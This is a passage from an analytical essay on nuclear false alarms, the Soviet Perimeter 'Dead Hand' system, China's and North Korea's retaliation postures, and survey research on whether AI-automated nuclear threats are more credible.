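| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2.40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2.49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

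Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced it, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines. The conference ended about four minutes after the first false display, but Strategic Air Command continued its alert for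 another 13 minutes.

Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski, the president's adviser, with a telephone call reporting some 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Those two calls convinced Brzezinski that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no attack. Accounts disagree about which false alarm this was. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated it to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since 2,200 is the sort of number the faulty chip produced, although Gates blamed an exercise tape.

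Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war in June, on the grounds that people had recognised the machines' errors. Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for calling a threat assessment conference ten minutes after everyone had good reason to think the data false. The senators thought the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, which Podvig finds "way too generous". He suspects that officers followed their checklists because the checklists had no instructions for what to do when nobody trusted the machine.

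The senators were right that nobody came close to firing a missile, but the June data were easy to reject. If the chip had sent the same plausible numbers to every command post, two of the three reasons for disbelieving them would have disappeared. The only one left would have been that the sensors had reported no attack.

The military made that check part of the procedure by requiring Strategic Air Command's duty officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Harold Brown still warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault, and told him to rely on "human safeguards".

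### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The best-known of those human safeguards was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was in charge of a satellite warning centre near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983. It was a tense time, as the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles.

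Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. He also distrusted the satellites, with good reason. He spent most of his working time fine-tuning the system's software, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radars, which should have picked up any missiles minutes later, showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

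Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Several levels of command stood between him and any decision to fire, and Soviet planners had long expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. By the early 1980s they were working towards a faster response, though specialists disagree about how far they had got. But Petrov could not know how his superiors would respond to a confirmed warning. His judgement also depended on his unusual knowledge of the system's weaknesses, so another officer on duty that night might have had less reason to doubt it.

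### Why one alarm proves so little

Even an accurate warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, that serious false alarms come once every two years, and that the sensors never miss a real attack. Over 10,000 years there would be 10 attacks and 5,000 false alarms, so about 0.2 per cent of alarms would be real.

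Suppose a second sensor wrongly confirmed only 1 in every 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If a president responded only when both sensors reported an attack, the 5,000 false alarms would fall to five, and ten of the fifteen confirmed alarms would be real.

This improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose instead that a shared fault triggers both sensors in 10 per cent of false alarms. That produces 500 false confirmations, and chance agreement adds four or five more.

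| Warning | Real attacks in 10,000 years | False alarms in 10,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Two independent sensors | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Two sensors, 10% chance of a shared fault | 10 | about 505 | 2% |

Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two sensors working on different physical principles confirm an attack. A satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket, while a radar bounces radio waves off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud might trigger a false alarm from the satellite but shouldn't produce a radar echo, and the moon can return a radar echo but doesn't look like rocket exhaust to the satellite. The McDonnell Douglas analysts therefore called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal".

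Two warning reports can check each other only if they stay separate until they reach the people who must judge them. In November 1979 and June 1980, the faults were in NORAD's computers and communications, after the sensors' data had been combined, so more sensors would not have helped an officer who looked only at NORAD's display. Officers could check the warnings because satellites and submarine-detecting radars also sent data directly to each command post. But the radars that tracked ICBMs reported only to NORAD. When Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs as detected by those radars on 3 June 1980, its staff had no direct feed from the radars to compare it with.

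The assumed rate of false alarms is also lower than the recorded one. Three false alarms reached a threat assessment conference in the eighteen months to June 1980, or two a year. At that rate, about one single-sensor alarm in 2,000 would be real. Even with the 67 per cent probability of a real attack when two independent sensors agree, a president who always fired on a confirmed warning would start a war by mistake one time in three.

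A crisis can make an alarm more likely to be real by raising the chance of attack. If that chance rose to 1 in 20 for a single tense month, while false alarms stayed at their usual rate of one every two years, a single-sensor alarm in that month would be real about 55 per cent of the time. An officer would be right to take it more seriously than in peacetime, provided the 1 in 20 was correct, but nobody can measure the chance of attack. If the true chance for the month was 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would be real only about 2 per cent of the time, so leaders who overestimate the danger will also trust a false alarm too much.

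### China's early warning counterstrike

Narang thought China might wait to retaliate until a nuclear strike had hit its territory, but that may be changing. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike". Erickson (2025), in *The Pentagon's New China Report*, describes this as "essentially launch-on-warning".

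The Pentagon reports that China's infrared satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the satellites' detections. China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles meant for launch on warning, and in December 2024 its forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession, as a counterstrike on warning would require. Much of this is inference. The Pentagon also noted malfunctioning lids on some silos, a serious defect in a force that has to fire within minutes.

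China thus has both kinds of sensor needed for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably doesn't require them to agree. They found that Chinese military writers put great weight on reacting quickly and look mainly to technical remedies for false alarms. Many of those writers want to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment, sometimes with AI, which could make it hard to tell whether two sensors had really agreed. An official at a missile research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

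Richter and Tom nevertheless think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. A writer in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to do so, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human decisions would still depend on accurate warnings, however. If China's leaders launched in response to a false alarm, they would unknowingly break their promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

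Richter and Tom acknowledge that the evidence about China's safeguards is thin. They would be more confident that China requires two types of sensor to agree (dual phenomenology) if its planners treated combined data as advisory or kept a separate assessment for each type of sensor, or if its leaders talked more about false alarms. They found few such signs in Chinese journals, but a government with this rule might well keep it secret.

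## The Soviet Perimeter system

A state that launches on warning mainly wants to fire its missiles before they are destroyed. Soviet planners also worried that no one would be left to order a launch. Their nuclear command was highly centralised, so a strike that killed the leaders in Moscow could leave hundreds of missiles intact but nobody with the authority to fire them. Perimeter, better known as "Dead Hand", was a system for sending those missiles a launch order even after such a strike.

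By about 1970, Moscow had chosen a strategy of absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. A government commission had recommended it, as Podvig explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). It could work only if orders could still reach the missiles after the first warheads had landed. Development of Perimeter began in 1974, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay that draws on David Hoffman's history of the programme.

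The fear of decapitation grew in the early 1980s. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first in 1983 under cover of a NATO exercise. In December of that year the United States began to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought they could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He said so in an interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. American officials maintained that the Pershings could not reach Moscow either. The deployment made Perimeter more urgent, but the Soviet Union had started work on the system nine years earlier.

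Soviet leaders may also have had a more personal motive for building Perimeter. At an exercise in 1972, officers told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens, and then asked him to push a button. A general later recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build Perimeter, later praised it for relieving politicians and generals of "unique responsibility".

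### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. The country's leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later order and authorised a reserve command post to launch under certain conditions. Podvig notes that this command did not launch any missiles by itself, so the leaders could send it without being sure that an attack was under way.

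Sensors then measured ground shock, radiation and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. According to some accounts, they also detected flashes of light. The system also checked whether it still had a link to the war room of the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces. If the link was working and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, Perimeter shut down, on the assumption that surviving officials could order any retaliation themselves. If the link was dead, authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Thompson (2009), who interviewed Yarynich, describes this sequence in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*.

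A launch from the bunker would begin with command rockets carrying radio transmitters. They would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously broadcasting the launch order and the codes to unlock the weapons, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. Missiles in silos could then fire without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too. The rockets had to outlast the missiles they commanded, and their silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary Soviet silos were built for.

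Perimeter's launch conditions resemble those in Eisenhower's order to Strategic Air Command, which also required a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with higher authority. American commanders held their launch authority for years at a time, whereas the Soviet bunker crew received theirs only when leaders activated the system in a crisis.

### The test of 1984 and the American rockets

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, pieced together what had happened from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article for the *New York Times*, the exercise went as follows:

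1. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. This allowed the station to act independently.
2. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order.
4. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

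The exercise showed that the radio relay worked over long distances, but it could not test whether the sensors would recognise a nuclear attack, since there were no nuclear explosions to detect. According to Thompson, Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, though Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, cites 1986 from the Russian defence ministry's website.

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System kept radio transmitters on a few missiles, ready to broadcast a recorded order to bombers, submarines and launch crews. The system had no sensors to trigger it, so someone with authority had to decide to attack, and a crew had to load the message and launch the rocket. The crews who heard the broadcast then had to fire their own missiles, whereas Perimeter could launch missiles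 without any action by their crews.

The United States relied more on people to guard against decapitation. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command post in the air around the clock. Its crews could send launch orders if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Thompson writes that the United States told the Soviet Union about these aircraft to deter an attack, and that it never connected its rockets to its nuclear-explosion sensors because it feared an accident. Some American analysts have since called for an equivalent of Perimeter.

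### How automatic it was

Blair's article, the best-known account of automatic launch, made Perimeter famous as a machine that would launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. But it also said that a small team had to be present in the bunker to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The dispute is about whether this team had a decision to make or only a procedure to follow. Blair later described the retaliation as "semi-automatic", in a passage that Williams (2009) quotes in *Doomsday Now*.

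Yarynich insisted that the crew had a choice. If there were explosions and all communications were broken, he told Thompson, the people in the bunker "can – I would like to underline can – launch". He added that Soviet engineers had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected them all. Yarynich was well placed to know. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that he spent 30 years in the rocket forces and the General Staff, and that his superiors had assigned him to perfect Perimeter when it was in trouble. But he was also proud of the system, and in 2009 he wasn't sure whether the crew would use a button, a key or some other switch.

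Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, gave the most direct contrary testimony. In December 1992 he told Hines and colleagues that a system already in place would launch every surviving missile when it sensed a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He was answering a question about an American directive that, according to press reports, called for early strikes on Soviet leaders, and he wanted to explain why such a plan would have been futile. He therefore had some reason to make retaliation sound certain.

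Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave the same researchers a different account. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But he said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and Hines and colleagues recorded that it "was never realized". If Surikov was right, Korobushin had told the researchers that a device he had helped to stop was operational. The published summaries of both conversations are based on notes, so a misunderstanding is also possible.

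Kataev's testimony seems to support Korobushin's. According to *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010), Kataev said that leaders would first unblock the system, after which sensors alone could launch the command rockets. But Kataev had taken part in Korobushin's interview, so the two accounts may not be independent.

A document from 1985 is more persuasive than any of these recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would switch on in a crisis. Podvig, who published the document in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), concludes that the Soviet Union never built the system. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for something that had just entered service. His complaint also fits Surikov's account, in which Akhromeyev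 rejected the trigger some time after September 1984.

The 2001 chapter on Soviet nuclear operations explains why the military might have been wary. In the original plan, leaders could activate Perimeter on a first warning, and the command rockets would then launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. A broken communications link would therefore have blocked the stop order, and the rockets would have launched as if the leaders were dead. The people who chose the final design took into account the possibility that nobody would be able to stop the process.

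Most likely, engineers designed an automatic trigger and some officials wanted it, but the system that went on duty still needed a person to launch it. How much freedom that person had is unknown, as Podvig acknowledges. If crews were under orders to launch whenever the conditions were met, they had little more discretion than Furtherance left an American general. Hoffman, quoted by Beudot, thought that crews, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button". Yarynich hoped that an officer might see no point in launching with half the world already destroyed, but when Thompson asked, he could not say what he would have done himself.

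Outsiders know even less about the system today. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin, who reports this, also mentions a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that the system's central component runs on artificial intelligence software. Even if true, the claim would not show that a machine now makes the launch decision, because the software could sort sensor readings and leave that decision to a crew.

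### Whether it allowed leaders to wait

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war less likely by restraining the Soviet leadership. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning and fears decapitation has a strong reason to fire while he still can. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can activate the system and wait to see whether anything explodes. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Explosions on Soviet territory are also much easier to confirm than launches thousands of miles away.

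The argument depends on what a leader wants from retaliation, because Perimeter protected the launch order but not the missiles. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles, 200 would survive an attack, and Perimeter raises the chance of an order reaching those 200 from 40 to 90 per cent.

| | Launch on warning | Wait, without Perimeter | Wait, with Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
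| Missiles able to fire | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that the order arrives | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Average number fired | 1,000 | 80 | 180 |
| Chance of no retaliation | 0% | 60% | 10% |

A leader who wants to fire as many missiles as possible gains little from Perimeter, since he still loses an average of 820 missiles by waiting, compared with 920 without the system. If he thinks 200 missiles are enough to deter or punish an attacker, the system removes most of his reason to hurry.

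There is some evidence that Soviet planners thought in the second way. One Soviet document was written on the assumption that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig takes this as a sign that the forces were under little pressure to fire early. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, was less optimistic about what Perimeter could achieve. By the time it operates, he said, "we will already have few means remaining" (translated by the blog russiandefpolicy).

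Perimeter's effect on what leaders would do is harder to show. The Soviet strategy of absorbing an attack before retaliating predated the system, and Podvig attributes it mainly to geography and the limited accuracy of American missiles. Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision, and American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most silos. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter neared completion, the Soviet Union also began preparing to retaliate faster, hardening its missiles so that they could take off while warheads were still landing nearby. Podvig maintains that even then the launch order would have come only after the first nuclear explosions.

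The generals and engineers did not all agree that the Soviet Union was prepared to wait until it had been hit before launching its missiles. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and he believed he had achieved it. By his figures, radar confirmed incoming missiles about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their command system and missiles to survive an attack. If he was right, Perimeter had not convinced those leaders that they could still retaliate after being hit.

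Part of the disagreement comes from a Russian term, *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, or "retaliatory-meeting strike". Some writers take it to mean launch on warning, and others a launch during an attack, after the first explosions. The 2001 chapter called launch on warning the main Soviet option, but Podvig now says that the Soviet Union did not rely on it. His later account draws on an interview with Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes, and it fits how the preliminary command worked. Korobushin's testimony could still be right, since a force that can launch within a minute can do so before an explosion as well as after one.

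Russia's recent statements also count against the idea that Perimeter made launch on warning unnecessary. Dvorkin (2015), a former rocket forces officer, saw "absolutely no reason" to think that current strategies had discarded launch on warning. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. These statements may be partly bluff, but Russia evidently wants others to believe that it might launch before an attack lands, even though it has kept Perimeter on duty for decades.

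### Errors in a crisis

When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied, "The system is not on." Leaving it off in peacetime prevents most accidents but offers little protection during a crisis, when leaders would switch it on and everyone would be most ready to believe an attack was under way.

An earthquake alone should not set off a system that also checks for light and radiation. A single real nuclear explosion, from an accident or a stray missile, is more worrying. Near Moscow, it could both set off the sensors and cut the link to the General Staff, so the two conditions would not be independent checks. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single explosion was a mistake and chosen not to retaliate. A crew that had lost contact with them could not know that they were alive and had decided to hold back.

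Communications can also fail without an enemy attack. Russia's central command system periodically fell into a neutral state in which it could not send orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, although Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening. An analysis by RAND lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war, alongside a false alarm from early warning and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. Outsiders cannot quantify that risk because the sensors' error rates and the crew's instructions are secret.

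### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet Union told the Americans nothing about Perimeter, even though a threat can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state for most of his presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system, and Moscow's chief arms negotiator at the time said the same.

One explanation for the secrecy is that the military feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Another is that Perimeter was meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders that they could safely wait before deciding to launch, which required only that they trust the system themselves. That would help explain the secrecy but not justify it, since announcing the system could also have discouraged a decapitating strike. Some Soviet officials recognised this. Belyakov's proposal for a fully automatic system included "a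 notification to the adversary" when leaders switched it on, but the idea never won enough support. In 2009, Yarynich was still arguing that Russia should publicise Perimeter so that it could deter an attack.

By 2025 Perimeter's nickname, "Dead Hand", was well enough known to be used as a taunt. On 31 July Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, was trading insults online with Donald Trump, who was pressing Moscow to end the war in Ukraine. Medvedev told Trump to remember how dangerous the supposedly mythical "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case such statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin's spokesman played the matter down, saying that American submarines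 were always on duty. Medvedev's reminder did not visibly make Trump more cautious, and it disclosed nothing about whether Perimeter worked or who controlled it.

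## North Korea's automatic retaliation law and the credibility of automated threats

On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted a law promising automatic nuclear retaliation. North Korea published the law, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Nobody outside North Korea has shown that it has a machine to carry out the promise. NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* described the law's passages on command and control as the most detailed official statements on the subject.

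### What the law and the constitution provide

Article 3 of the law, as reported in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*, puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of Kim Jong Un and gives him "all decisive powers" over them. It also creates a state nuclear command organisation to assist him. Under a third clause, if an attack by hostile forces places this command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads this as a warning that killing the leadership would not neutralise the country's nuclear weapons.

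Taken literally, the trigger is very broad. Kim need not be dead or out of contact, the attack need not be nuclear, and a missile that narrowly missed a command post might be enough. The clause doesn't specify who would judge whether the system was in danger, and it provides no way to stop the strike.

The constitution is separate from the retaliation law. North Korea's parliament approved the latest version in March 2026, and South Korea's unification ministry released the text on 5 May. Under Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces and "may delegate" the power to use them to a national command organisation, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*.

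| | Nuclear forces law (2022), Article 3 | Constitution (2026), Article 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | A strike "shall" follow | Kim "may" delegate |
| Trigger | An attack endangers the nuclear command system | None |
| Who would act | Unspecified | A state nuclear command body |
| Response | A strike under a plan made beforehand | Unspecified |

Many news reports in May 2026 merged the two. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited the Telegraph for the claim that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if an enemy assassinated Kim. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026) added that North Korea had made the change after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

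The translated constitution contains no requirement for automatic nuclear retaliation. The translation omits only two articles, both from the chapter on state institutions. The automatic retaliation clause comes from the 2022 law, which predates Khamenei's death by more than three years. Some reports were only partly right about this. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* attributes the clause to the nuclear law in the article but to the constitution in the headline. South Korea's intelligence service briefed members of parliament on the constitution on 7 May, but The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026) mainly covered its milder language towards the South and did not mention automatic retaliation.

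### Old arrangement or new model

Specialists who read the texts correctly disagree about how much Article 89 changed. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), it "merely codifies and publicizes" plans that North Korea had probably made long before for a war or a strike on its leaders. On this view, the 2022 law already allowed authority to pass down from Kim.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats Article 89 as a new model of command and as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. North Korea is spreading its nuclear weapons across mobile launchers and other platforms, and the institute suggests that it made the change because units that move to remote areas to survive may lose contact with Kim. The institute writes at one point that Kim "should" delegate under the constitution,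 but its own side-by-side translation says "may". It also acknowledges that Kim's willingness to delegate is unclear.

Both sides have a point, because the 2022 clause implies delegation without mentioning it. If only Kim can order a strike, a strike after his death requires that someone or something already has permission to launch it. In 2022 the analyst Ankit Panda suggested that a senior official might receive that authority, as reported in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

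In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses wrote that reading the clause as pre-delegation might be "an excessive interpretation", and that North Korea more likely had something like Perimeter in mind. Lee described Perimeter as fully automatic, but most of the evidence suggests that it depended on a crew in a bunker. If so, a North Korean copy would also involve delegating authority to someone.

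Article 89 makes Panda's reading more plausible by naming a body that could receive the authority, but it doesn't specify when Kim would hand it over. The article would help against a surprise attack that killed Kim only if he had already delegated the authority. If he waits for a crisis to do so, he keeps full control in peacetime, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter, but he may be killed before he delegates it.

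The people who receive the authority may also die with him. Lee expected the command organisation to include senior state, party and military figures. According to Bulin, Israel's attack on Iran's leadership in February 2026 killed Khamenei and about 40 key military officials.

### The fear of decapitation

North Korea has specific reasons to fear such a strike. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers, before they fire if necessary. Its "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation" plan targets the North's leaders and main military facilities. Davenport notes that South Korea and the United States have also simulated a decapitation strike in joint exercises. Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign of worsening conditions when North Korea passed the 2022 law, according to *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters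 report in Lincoln Daily News.

Events in early 2026 made the danger more vivid. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. On 28 February, an Israeli strike killed Khamenei in Tehran during a joint operation with the United States. North Korea's parliament approved the constitution in March, and Bulin calls the changes a likely response to these events.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because North Korea may have added the delegation sentence before Khamenei died. 38 North thinks the text probably combines amendments from several parliamentary sessions since 2021. The sentence was missing from the 2023 constitution, so North Korea could have added it at any time between then and March 2026.

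A promise to retaliate automatically may discourage South Korea from attacking Kim. But if South Korean commanders thought war was unavoidable, the same promise would give them a reason to destroy every launcher they could find at the start. North Korea would then have more reason to fire early, which is the reciprocal fear Schelling described. Analysts told Reuters in 2022 that giving launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could also make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

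### A promise without a known machine

"Automatically" can describe an order to people as well as the action of a machine. American generals, for example, would have carried out the full nuclear response that the Furtherance instructions required. A North Korean officer could likewise satisfy the 2022 law by carrying out sealed orders.

An automatic retaliation system would need sensors to detect the attack, a way to tell whether the leaders could still give orders, and a link to missiles that were ready to fire. Outsiders have little evidence that North Korea has any of these. Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*, written before the law, could not establish whether the country had completed a nuclear command system of any kind. Lee considered its early warning weak and thought it would probably try to build an equivalent of Perimeter in the long term.

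North Korea would also have a harder detection problem than the Soviet Union did. Perimeter used sensors to detect nuclear explosions, which release radiation and shake the ground. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so its missiles would hit Kim's command posts with conventional explosives. A machine would have to distinguish such an attack from an accident or a communications failure without radiation to confirm it. For now, standing orders to trusted officers therefore seem more likely than an automatic system.

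North Korea had a motive to promise automatic retaliation whether or not it could build such a machine. The claim is easy to make, and it might protect Kim if his enemies believe it.

### A threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used survey experiments to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. A computer would not be deterred by the prospect of nuclear retaliation unless it was programmed to be, so a leader who gives it the decision may seem more likely to carry out the threat. In Schelling's example, a buyer gains the same advantage by sending an agent who cannot raise the offer.

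The surveys describe a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, artificial intelligence will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

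The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | 9 points higher |
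| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the public's expectation of nuclear use increased by over 13 points. This figure may come from the second survey, since they describe a sample of over 1,000 people.

The first survey included a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed it from the later surveys because a real system might well have an override. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

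The MPs showed the reverse pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a person or a machine controlled the weapon. But they were 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Putin when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 117.

An estimate of 39 per cent is surprisingly low for a machine that will supposedly fire as soon as it detects a NATO attack. The MPs must have doubted that it would work as described, or assumed that Putin could still stop it.

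It is harder to explain why more MPs would back down from a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. But a chance of exactly 39 per cent carries the same expected loss as one that could be anywhere from 9 to 69 per cent and averages 39, so this explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself, as many people do. MPs might also have found it easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

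The design may also have affected the MPs' answers. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order, and could see what had changed between them. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, although the paper cites research suggesting that such guesses rarely alter results.

Automating a threat also seems to affect MPs less than making it explicit. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after a vague warning from Putin, 38.5 per cent after an explicit, human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent after an automated one.

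The MPs surveyed matched the party makeup of the House of Commons fairly well, but the average MP isn't a nuclear expert, and few would take part in a decision like this. The survey also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, in which ministers would have secret intelligence and allies to consult. The results are evidence of first reactions to an unfamiliar threat, and those reactions could change once officials had time to study it.

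The survey's results also apply only loosely to North Korea. The Russian threat in the survey protects a conquest, so the main doubt is whether Putin would be willing to carry it out. If someone killed Kim, few people would doubt that his followers wanted revenge, but they would doubt that anyone could still order it. A machine would help by making retaliation possible, whether or not it strengthened the regime's resolve.

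### Proving that the machine exists

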